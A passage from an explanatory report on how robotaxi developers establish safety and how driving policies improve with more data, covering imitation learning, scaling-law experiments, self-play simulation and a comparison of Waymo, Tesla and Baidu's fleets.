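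Requiring developers to start again from zero is too strict, however. A change in how the car treats ambulances probably won't affect how it treats red lights, and developers have other evidence besides mileage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines road miles with what assessors believed beforehand, for example because they had verified a simple backup system that can stop the car. If the assessors start out 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If they are only 10 percent confident, they need 476 million, more than in the original calculation.

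*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) surveys more recent methods that let assessors carry over some of the old version's miles if they can justify assuming that the new version is better. Other methods allow more driving in stages as safe miles accumulate. These methods depend on good records. Salako and Muhammad show that a failure log that omits the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. For a safety monitor, the missing detail might be whether it overlooked a danger or braked unnecessarily. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list, a researcher who works on such methods wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove.

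Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix more than two years before it reached a million driverless miles, so the 275-million-mile figure for deaths can't explain when the first service began. It does help to explain why companies had to build confidence in slower and less direct ways. They can learn more quickly from less serious events, such as injuries. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 3.9 million miles without an injury, which 500 taxis could drive in two months. A record with no injuries is unlikely, though, and showing a 20 percent improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near-accidents predict accidents well in the rare, difficult cases.

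### Small errors that compound

Recordings of good human driving show what to do from the positions good drivers get into. When a policy trained on them drives by itself, its small errors take it to other positions. If it drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, few of its training examples start from there, so its next steering choice is more likely to be wrong and the drift can grow.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much mistakes can compound when a policy learns by imitating an expert. They assume the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert also meets. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the policy would average Tε of them over T steps. But one mistake can take it into unfamiliar situations, where it may get every later step wrong. This can begin at any of the T steps and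 spoil up to T steps, so the average can be as high as T²ε. For example, if a policy makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000, the first formula gives 0.01 mistakes over ten seconds and the second gives 1.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert drives, and engineers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and engineers record the situations it gets into.
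3. The expert marks the right action for each of those situations.
4. Engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy and return to step 2.

If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the policy's mistakes now grow in proportion to T instead of T². The guarantee is weaker for mistakes that nobody could recover from, such as pulling out in front of a truck.

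DAgger was tested in a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A policy that simply copied a human player did not fall off less often when it had more laps to copy, because most of the laps were very similar. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 examples a round, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free. In both games, more data of the same kind did not help, though these were very simple policies and a large network might do better with the same recordings.

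For a robotaxi company, the kind of mile therefore matters as well as the number. A private car driven by a human supplies more of step 1. A test car with a safety driver comes closer to steps 2 and 3, because the policy makes mistakes while driving and the human shows how to recover from them. Those miles are expensive, and a careful safety driver will take over before the car strays very far.

Foster and colleagues argue that earlier theory made copying look worse than it is. They train the policy with log loss, a standard measure that penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, even without DAgger, if the model can represent the expert, one policy covers every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse, relative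 to the expert, on longer tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that copying must fail. It is not a strong reason to trust copying on the road, because human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation, and with a variable expert the quadratic growth can return. Foster and colleagues also accept that copying is probably unstable in some practical uses.

In a simulator, a policy can make its own mistakes and learn to correct them without endangering anyone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives this some theoretical support by proving that a learner can beat quadratic growth if it knows how the world responds to each action and the expert is consistent. Another method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the software infers a human driver's goal from their driving and then practises achieving it. According to *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning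 without Compounding Errors*, this can avoid quadratic growth and needs fewer human examples than copying does. Such practice relies more on computing power than on cars, so it reduces the advantage of having the largest fleet.

The simulator has to be realistic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking its realism is as hard as checking the driving policy itself. A simulator may predict one policy's accident rate correctly and still be wrong about another's. The new policy might, on rare occasions, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would. This is a strong objection to using simulation to prove safety, but it matters less for training, where a simulator can be wrong in places if road tests catch the resulting errors.

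### Rare events in training

Even when a fleet has recorded a rare event, the policy may learn little from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace this to how neural networks learn. At each training step, software works out how to adjust the network to do better on each example in a batch, then averages the adjustments. Uneventful driving adds mostly noise to that average. If one example in a million is dangerous and each batch holds 1,000 examples, only about one batch in a thousand will include a dangerous one.

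They compare this average with one that counts only the dangerous examples. Both point in the right direction on average. But if dangerous examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, the ordinary average has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other, which means it is noisier. If one example in a million is dangerous, its variance is at least a million times as large. The same assumptions imply that an event ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as much data to learn from, but only about ten times as much if engineers first pick out the examples that matter.

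The result depends on two assumptions, that uneventful examples contribute nothing on average and that the adjustments are about equally large for both kinds of example. Liu and Feng think the second holds best early in training, so the factor of a million is at most a rough guide. They also report that existing methods for uneven data can usually handle fewer than a thousand common examples for each rare one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million. The problem gets worse as the cars improve, because safer driving produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

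The most direct remedy is to train on selected events, such as those that Waymo's Critic flags or that Tesla proposed to find with its shadow mode. Engineers must first decide what counts as a dangerous event, which is difficult. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that the policy needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what the car did right when it escaped. Selection makes a large fleet more useful, because the fleet still has to encounter the events before anyone can select them.

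Engineers can also use simulation to turn one recorded event into many, with different speeds, distances and weather. This works less well for situations that no car has encountered and no engineer has thought of, where the policy has to generalise from what it has learned, as people do. Liu and Feng note that humans typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. They see promise in large language and vision-language models, which contain knowledge from outside driving, though such models can produce false information.

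They also suggest making dangerous events less common, for example with formal safety rules or roadside sensors that detect what the car can't. A company can get some of the same benefit by choosing an easier operating domain, as Waymo did when it opened in the Phoenix suburbs before San Francisco.

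## Experiments on how driving software improves with more data

Theory can't predict how much a driving policy will improve with ten times as much data, so since 2018 researchers have trained policies on datasets of different sizes and kinds and tested them.

Most of the largest experiments rely on open-loop tests, which measure how far the policy's proposed path is from the path a human driver took in a recording. These are much easier to run than closed-loop tests, in which the policy controls the car, but a policy can score well on an open-loop test and still drive badly.

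### Early experiments with copying

*ChauffeurNet* compared several versions of Waymo's driving network and found that one that only copied human drivers did better than the final version in an open-loop test but worse in closed-loop simulation. In 20 closed-loop trials, the simulated car had to get past a parked car. The copying version hit the parked car about half the time, while the final version, which was also trained with artificial examples and penalties, hit it in 10 percent of trials. In another 20 trials, the car started out of position as it approached a curve. Only the final version recovered, and it did so every time.

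Copying can also teach a policy the wrong cue. In recordings, a car always slows down before it stops at a stop sign, so a network that can see its own recent motion may learn to stop only when it is already slowing. It will then drive past the sign unless something else starts the braking. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that policies trained to copy recordings had similar trouble setting off again after a stop, because a stationary car in a recording nearly always stays stationary for the next moment.

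Codevilla and colleagues collected 100 hours of driving by an expert program in a simulated town, trained policies on it, and tested them in closed loop. Beyond some point, more data brought smaller gains, and in unfamiliar surroundings it could make the policy worse. They explain that most new driving resembles the old, so routine behaviour increasingly dominates what the policy learns. An experiment with one simulated town is weak evidence that more data would harm a modern policy trained on recordings from a varied fleet, but the explanation fits several later results.

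In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) looked at difficult situations separately. They divided more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco into 10-second segments. Another model estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in each segment. In their closed-loop test, a policy failed if it hit anything or left the road.

| Training method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
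|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 6.4 million, unselected | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99% |
| Copying | 400,000, hardest tenth | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Copying with practice in a simulator | 400,000, hardest tenth | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Copying with reinforcement learning | 400,000, hardest tenth | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Choosing the hardest tenth cut failures on the most difficult segments by about 40 percent, with one sixteenth as many segments. But the selection can be too narrow. When the researchers trained the copying policy on only the hardest 1 percent, its failure rate on those segments was 7.7 percent, presumably because it had seen too little ordinary driving.

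Reinforcement learning cut failures on the hardest segments by 38 percent compared with the best imitation method. It brought no improvement on ordinary driving, and the policy covered only 88 percent of the human's distance, so some of the gain may have come from driving more timidly. The simulated traffic also followed its recorded paths and couldn't react to the car. The researchers examined 40 of this policy's failures, and in 15 of them a replayed road user had run into the car.

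### Waymo's scaling laws

None of these experiments used nearly as much data as a large fleet can record. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, all by Waymo's safety drivers with the self-driving system off. They trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model received five seconds of history, consisting of road lines, traffic lights and the positions of objects that Waymo's perception software had already identified. It then predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once.

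The researchers measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what the road users actually did. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources spent on training:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is the amount of computing used in training, and L is the lowest loss that any model reached with that amount. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For example, if a model's loss is 1.0, L∞ is 0.8, and each tenfold increase in computing halves the difference between them, the loss falls to 0.9 with ten times the computing, 0.85 with a hundred times, and 0.825 with a thousand times.

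A formula without L∞ fitted Waymo's measurements less well, which means the gains were already starting to flatten. Some of the remaining loss may be permanent, since nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. But Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect that it comes from the limits of their experiment, which reused overlapping pieces of the same recordings and gave the models only basic information about each scene. If they are right, richer data could lower L∞ even where more of the same data would not.

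They also worked out how to divide a computing budget, C, between a bigger model and more data. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63, and the best number of training examples to C^0.44. A company with ten times the computing budget should therefore make its model about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as much data.

The same exponents imply that a company with ten times as much data needs a model about 27 times as large and roughly 190 times as much computing to make full use of it. These figures are rough because small errors in the exponents change them a lot. A company could also train a smaller model on all the data, which is less efficient in training but produces a model that needs less computing to run in a car. Even so, if a fleet in 2015 had recorded ten times as many miles, its company would have needed far more computing power to exploit them, and computing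 was much more expensive then.

For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data, which favours large fleets. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a lot of it to learn less common behaviour.

When the researchers removed Waymo's own car from the training examples, the models still learned to predict how it would drive by watching other road users. Ten miles of watching others were as useful as two or three miles of examples from Waymo's own car. A car in traffic therefore collects more useful data than its own driving alone provides. However, Waymo's sensors recorded the other vehicles on the same roads, so video from different cars might be less useful.

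Finally, the researchers adapted the models to drive and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations, where some of the traffic could react. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the training budget grew, again towards a floor. This is the best published evidence that scaling up improves driving as well as prediction. But data, model size and computing all grew together, so the effect of the extra data can't be isolated, and the researchers say their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

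### Where the gains flatten

Other researchers have changed only the amount of data, with less encouraging results. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a network that turns a forward camera's image directly into a path for the next three seconds. Their training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the error at the end of the path by less than 3 percent, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

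They estimate that another 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent improvement would take 29,000, and a 5 percent improvement would take 273,000. The 500 taxis in the earlier examples could record 273,000 hours in about 14 weeks at 25 miles an hour, so a large fleet could collect the data. But the constants in their fitted formula imply that even unlimited data of the same kind would reduce this network's error by only about 7 percent.

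The network's size caused that limit. When Naumann and colleagues enlarged the network from 18 million to 32 million parameters, it reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. A company using the larger network would therefore have needed only a little over a third as much data.

The gains stopped much sooner in closed loop. The researchers had the networks drive on two simulated highways with very little traffic and measured how far each went before leaving the road. The distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. It did not help to enlarge the part of the network that plans the path or to make the training images look more like the simulator's. The researchers attribute part of the gap to compounding errors and recommend training on recoveries from mistakes or in closed loop.

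Zheng, Yang and colleagues found a similar split in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). They worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and used up to 4 million driving examples, about 30,000 hours, from cars with seven cameras and lidar. In open loop, the average error fell in proportion to X^−0.188, where X is the number of examples. Ten times the data cut the error by about 35 percent. Halving the error takes 40 times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes roughly 200,000 times. The square-root rule from theory requires only a hundred times the data for a tenfold improvement, though it describes a different kind of error.

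The closed-loop test used computer reconstructions of 100 real scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between about 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly. Zheng and colleagues suspect that small errors in the path matter little for safety in most scenes, so reducing them further prevents few additional crashes.

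These results seem to conflict with Waymo's. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found a weak link between open-loop and closed-loop scores because they compared models with different designs, while Waymo changed only the scale. This can't explain NVIDIA's result, since Naumann and colleagues also kept the design constant as they added data. The results more likely differ because the models and tests did. Waymo's models received objects that other software had already identified, and Waymo enlarged the models as it added data. NVIDIA's network had to interpret simulated images after training on real ones, and had no information about how the scene had been changing.

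Newer experiments also suggest that the design of the model affects where gains flatten. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a copying policy's closed-loop results nearly leveled off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. On a private driving dataset, *NTR* (2026) found that errors were still falling at 1.6 million examples, but it measured them only in open loop because no simulator was available for that dataset. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that gains diminished for planners that give a single answer, while diffusion planners, which can generate several plausible paths, kept improving up to the largest dataset.

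A plausible reason for that difference is that a planner that must give one answer may average the choices human drivers make. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into the obstacle, and more recordings of the same two choices will not correct it.

### Rare scenarios and the choice of data

If more data from routine driving soon stops improving a policy much, a company can try adding data on its weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues tested this on two kinds of manoeuvre between main roads and side roads that their model handled badly. They kept the training set at 2 million examples but replaced some with examples of these manoeuvres.

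The researchers increased the number of examples of one manoeuvre from 4,972 to 21,836, and its average open-loop error fell by 33 percent. For the other manoeuvre, they increased the number from 643 to 2,569, and the error fell by 23 percent. By their fitted formula, quadrupling the whole dataset would reduce the overall error by about 23 percent but require 6 million more examples. The targeted additions reduced error by a similar or greater percentage for these two manoeuvres, with roughly 17,000 and 1,900 more examples. The comparison is rough because the formula's figure is an average over all kinds of driving.

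Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Divide the available recordings into groups, such as different kinds of driving.
2. Fit a scaling law to each group, to estimate how much more of it would improve each measure of driving.
3. Add data from the group that promises the largest gain, then repeat.

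On a benchmark that scores compliance with driving rules, this procedure beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80 percent less data.

Selection still favours a company with a big fleet. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of difficult driving, contains 4,021 short recordings, about 12 hours in total, of situations that each occur with a frequency below 0.03 percent. If that frequency refers to driving time, finding 12 hours of any one such situation would take at least 40,000 hours of driving, or about a million miles at 25 miles an hour. Collecting many kinds at once takes less. The dataset's test is open-loop, so it doesn't show whether a policy could carry out its plan. But it scores the policy's path using human ratings, because an unusual situation may have several good responses, and this measures judgement better than distance from a single recorded path does.

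A model may also handle some situations it has never seen. Zheng and colleagues left two kinds of scenario out of training: steering around an obstacle at high speed, and queuing at a red light in order to turn. With 50,000 examples of other driving, the model did worse in these scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap disappeared, apparently because the model could combine fast driving with what it had learned about avoiding obstacles at low speed. Large, varied datasets can therefore help with some rare events they don't contain, which makes the long tail less daunting. But both scenarios combined things the model already knew, and a burning vehicle or a police officer waving traffic through a red light may have less in common with ordinary driving.

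Researchers have begun to generate such examples artificially. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that converts videos from different sources into the multi-camera views a driving policy needs. Adding its output improved closed-loop driving in selected cases with unusual vehicles, cyclists and complex intersections. The source of the videos also matters. One source included workers and police officers directing traffic by hand, but the Waymo data the researchers added had almost no such scenes.

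### Practice without human drivers

Driving software can also be trained without fleet data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple using no recordings of human driving. The policy learned through self-play, which means interacting with copies of itself. The copies improved as it did, so the traffic became more skilled during training.

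The simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users on one of eight artificial maps and gives each a destination. The same six-million-parameter network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user receives rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and braking or accelerating too hard. The simulator varies how strong these rewards and penalties are, so some drivers are cautious and a few drive against the traffic. No driver is told which kind the others are, so the network has to learn to cope with all of them.

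As the policy improved, it learned less from uneventful driving, the problem Liu and Feng describe. Gigaflow therefore discards up to 80 percent of the experience and keeps the moments when an action turned out much better or worse than expected.

One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about a billion miles, which is more than three times the autonomous mileage Waymo had accumulated by October 2026. The run takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs under $8,000, at the researchers' price of less than $5 per million kilometres. The policy still needed far more practice than a human would, taking about 90 million kilometres to learn to merge reliably when an obstruction closed all but one lane.

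Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy in closed loop on three outside benchmarks, two of which use recorded real-world scenes. The policy beat the best specialised system on each without training on the benchmarks' data. When they filled Gigaflow's own roads with cautious copies of the policy, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes.

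The last comparison overstates how well the software drives, because the policy knew where nearby road users were without having to recognise them in camera images, and it shared the road with drivers that behaved as it did. Its success on the benchmarks is more persuasive, but *CaRL* (2025) describes it as a transfer from one simulator to others, not yet to real roads. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow uses only artificial maps and that its road users all move in similar ways. Realistic camera images would add perception to the simulation, but *SimScale* (2025) warns that cost and the realism of the images still limit this kind of self-play.

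Other groups have also found Gigaflow's performance hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used a similar approach to train models for driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but they did not reach that level.

Self-play can produce driving policies that work well with one another but badly with people. For example, a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive on the wrong side of the road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how much human driving data it takes to prevent this. They trained a small network to copy human drivers, then trained a second policy by self-play, penalizing it for straying too far from what the first would do.

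The table gives the share of 10,000 nine-second test scenes in which the policy caused a collision. The other road users followed their recorded paths. For comparison, the table also includes a leading imitation method that had some extra closed-loop training.

| Human driving data | Imitation method | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
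| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | not tested |

The imitation method kept improving, but each halving of its collision rate took a larger increase in data, from three times as much for the first to about 42 times for the last. With self-play, half an hour of human driving cut the collision rate by two thirds, and more human data made no clear difference. That half hour also did better than 52 days of human driving without self-play.

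These results don't show that half an hour of recordings could replace a fleet, because the road layouts, starting positions and destinations used in self-play all came from scenes recorded by Waymo's fleet. On the 200 hardest scenes, the policy's collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues also say it is an open question how well the results would carry over to real roads.

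Still, a company that can simulate traffic well needs fewer demonstrations of ordinary driving, and its recordings become more valuable as a source of unusual scenes and as a check on the simulator. Google's engineers did not have cheap simulation on the experiment's scale in 2009, so they could not have used it to make up for a shortage of cars.

### From test scores to miles between failures

Halving a driving policy's collisions in a benchmark may not double the distance the car travels between serious crashes. None of these experiments measured how benchmark collisions relate to serious crashes on the road.

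Part of the difficulty is that the tests are short. Ten thousand scenes of nine seconds add up to 25 hours, or about 625 miles at 25 miles an hour. If a policy passed every scene, the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths would show with 95 percent confidence only that it averaged more than about 200 miles between failures. American drivers average about half a million miles between police-reported crashes. A benchmark of difficult scenes reveals more per mile than ordinary driving does, but converting its score into a crash rate requires knowing how often such scenes occur.

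The count also depends on who is blamed. In one of its benchmarks, the Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or one in every 236. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that only five, or one in about 8,800 scenes, were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, the simulator had started two road users on top of each other or a simulated car had swerved into the policy's path. These explanations are reasonable, but the collision rate in this one test still varies 37-fold depending on which collisions are counted.

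Serious failures may not fall at the same rate as all failures. In one comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, adding human data to self-play cut the collisions the policy caused from 213 to 62, a fall of 71 percent. The share of those collisions with a change of speed above 15 miles an hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. Severe collisions therefore fell by about 98 percent, from about 50 to one, though a count of one is too small to give a reliable rate. In another experiment the opposite could happen, with a policy learning to avoid minor scrapes while its worst failures remained.

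Open-loop scores are an even weaker guide to crash rates. A path that is half a metre off may be harmless on an empty road and fatal beside a cyclist, yet both errors count equally in an average distance. The formula Zheng and colleagues fitted therefore can't predict how much data a company would need to halve its crashes.

A direct test would train the same driving policy on several amounts of data, put each version on real roads and count the serious failures. Comparing death rates might require each version to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and the versions trained on the least data would be dangerous. The nearest practical substitute is to compare companies that had very different amounts of data, although their sensors, software and operating domains also differed.

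## Waymo, Tesla and others compared: did more data win?

Since at least 2016, Tesla has had far more driving to learn from than any robotaxi company. At the rate its Autopilot chief gave that year, Tesla's cars covered 10 million miles in about four days, while Waymo's fleet took until 2018 to reach the same total. Yet Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, and Tesla did not carry passengers without an employee in the car until January 2026.

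The companies differ in much more than data, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The table also includes Baidu's Apollo Go. FSD is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) package.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles available for learning | Over 300 million autonomous (October 2026), plus manual driving | Over 10 billion with FSD (June 2026), plus customers' other driving | Over 240 million autonomous (October 2026) |
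| Driverless miles | Over 220 million (March 2026) | Nearly 2 million (September 2026) | Not given separately |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Detailed maps | Yes | No | Yes |
| First driverless service for the public | Phoenix, October 2020 | Austin, January 2026 | Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 |
| Present scale | 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas (October 2026) | Driverless rides in 6 metropolitan areas (July 2026) | Active in 30 cities, including test sites (October 2026) |

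Apollo Go's mileage and city count come from Baidu's third-quarter results, as 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*. They are hard to compare with Waymo's because the mileage may include driving with staff on board, and the cities include London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go was still testing.

### How Tesla collects data from customers' cars

Tesla's whole fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data every day, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), a talk by the head of the company's AI team. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 130 million miles a day, so the fleet can match Waymo's entire autonomous mileage in less than three days.

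Uploading all of it would be impractical. In 2021 Tesla was training on roughly a million ten-second clips that took up 1.5 petabytes, according to NVIDIA. That is 540 gigabytes per hour of driving. At the same rate, one day of the fleet's driving would now take up about 2.4 billion gigabytes. Most of it would also show uneventful highway driving, which is of little use for training.

Tesla therefore selects recordings before they leave the car. It does this with triggers, which are rules that run on the car's computer and look for a particular kind of scene. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) gives the example of stop signs, which vary in shape and position and may be half hidden by trees. Combined with the account in Dynamically Typed, a machine learning newsletter, the process works roughly like this:

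1. Engineers write a trigger that picks out anything likely to be a stop sign.
2. Customers' cars run the trigger as they drive and upload what it finds. The stop-sign sample had about 10,000 images.
3. Tesla labels the images, adds them to its training data and retrains the network.
4. The new network runs silently in customers' cars in shadow mode, and Tesla logs its mistakes.
5. Engineers use the mistakes to refine the trigger, and repeat the process until the network is good enough to release.

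Shadow mode can flag a scene for review when the software would have acted differently from the driver, but the difference doesn't show which of them was right. Other triggers don't require a comparison with a human driver. In 2021, when Tesla was retraining its software to detect objects with cameras alone, its engineers used more than 200 triggers, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Some flagged disagreements between two cameras, or between a camera and the radar that Tesla's cars then carried. Others flagged difficult scenes, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on their roofs. The triggers took four months to develop, and a bigger fleet would not have made that work much faster.

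Labelling was the next bottleneck. Tesla employed its own labellers in the United States, but the networks needed more labelled examples than these workers could produce, so the company built software to do most of the labelling, as CleanTechnica (2021) reports. The software used neural networks too large and slow to run in a car. Because it worked on finished recordings, it could also use later parts of a clip to identify an object seen earlier.

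Tesla's million clips from 2021 total only about 2,800 hours of driving. Waymo researchers used 447,000 hours, about 160 times as much, in their study of scaling laws. This comparison overstates Waymo's advantage, because Tesla had chosen its clips for their difficulty and has surely collected many more since. But it shows that the distance a company's cars have driven is a poor measure of how much data the company trains on, and that a large fleet mainly gives Tesla more driving to choose from.

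That choice is most valuable for events nobody could safely stage. Elluswamy showed a recording in which a car ahead of a Tesla swerved and skidded into a barrier. The Tesla began braking before the other car hit anything, while that car was still moving out of the Tesla's path. Elluswamy credits the early braking to training on many rare events from the fleet. The company chose this single example, but a car would be unlikely to learn that kind of skill from another million miles of quiet highway.

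### What Waymo gets from fewer cars

A Waymo car records more about each scene than a Tesla does. Its lidar measures the distance to nearby objects directly, while Tesla's software has to infer distance from images. These measurements make recordings easier to label accurately. By 2021, Waymo also used large models to label its recordings automatically (Waymo, 2021), so automatic labelling did not distinguish it from Tesla.

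Waymo's miles were also more useful, at least at first. Its software did much of the driving, so the recordings included the software's mistakes, while recordings of Tesla customers driving manually did not. Tesla later got similar data from miles driven with FSD, where customers correct the software's mistakes by taking over, much as the expert does in DAgger.

But Tesla has had many such miles only recently. Briefly's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* gives these annual totals:

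| Year | Miles driven with FSD |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million |
| 2022 | 80 million |
| 2023 | 670 million |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion |

Waymo's test cars had passed 10 million miles by the end of 2018. Tesla's older Autopilot software had covered far more miles, mostly on highways, but excluding those miles, Tesla didn't overtake Waymo until 2022. Tesla's lead in the most useful kind of data is therefore much newer than its lead in total mileage.

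### Tesla's service since June 2025

The quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles that Tesla reported in Austin in October 2025 were not driverless, because its taxis there still had employees on board (Webull, *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

| Date | Place | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Austin | Service began with an employee in each car |
| January 2026 | Austin | First public rides with no employee in the car |
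| April 2026 | Dallas and Houston | Driverless rides began |
| July 2026 | Miami, Orlando and Tampa | Driverless rides began |
| August 2026 | Austin | The whole fleet appeared to be running without employees |

Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives the dates for Dallas and Houston. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives those for Florida and still lists safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

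Tesla took months to remove the employees from its Austin cars, although Elluswamy's talk, posted in early February, gave the impression that they had already gone. By late July, customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's taxis across all its cities, but only 380,000 of those without an employee in the car, according to The Standard. In August, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reported that two weeks of observations by an independent tracking site suggested the whole Austin fleet was running without employees in the cars. Bonk (2026) was similarly cautious in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

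Mileage then rose quickly. On 3 September, Tesla announced that it had passed a million miles without anyone supervising from inside the car (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The same day, it began using the Cybercab for rides in Austin. The Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. By the end of September, Tesla's driverless total was nearly 2 million miles, according to 苏 (2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*).

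Waymo averaged roughly 3 million miles a week between March and October, so it would have covered Tesla's whole driverless total in about five days. In July, Tesla's service was often limited to the outskirts of its cities, far short of Musk's forecast that it would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. When an analyst asked what was keeping Tesla from adding vehicles, Elluswamy replied that growth was exponential but still at an early stage, CTV News reports. Musk gave a different reason on the same call, saying that if a Tesla taxi injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down, according to AllMind.

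### How many miles Musk thought it would take

In a 2016 plan for Tesla, Musk expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles before they approved self-driving cars. In January 2026, he estimated that safe driving without supervision would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because of reality's "super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*. Electrek described the new figure as a moved goalpost, which is partly unfair because the first estimate was about regulatory approval and the second was about what the software needed in order to learn.

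The 10 billion estimate is hard to test because it isn't clear which miles count. If every mile in a Tesla counts, the fleet now drives that far in about 11 weeks. If only miles driven with FSD count, Tesla had about 7.3 billion at the end of 2025 and passed 10 billion by June 2026. If only miles that Tesla has uploaded and trained on count, the company may still be far short, because it uploads so little.

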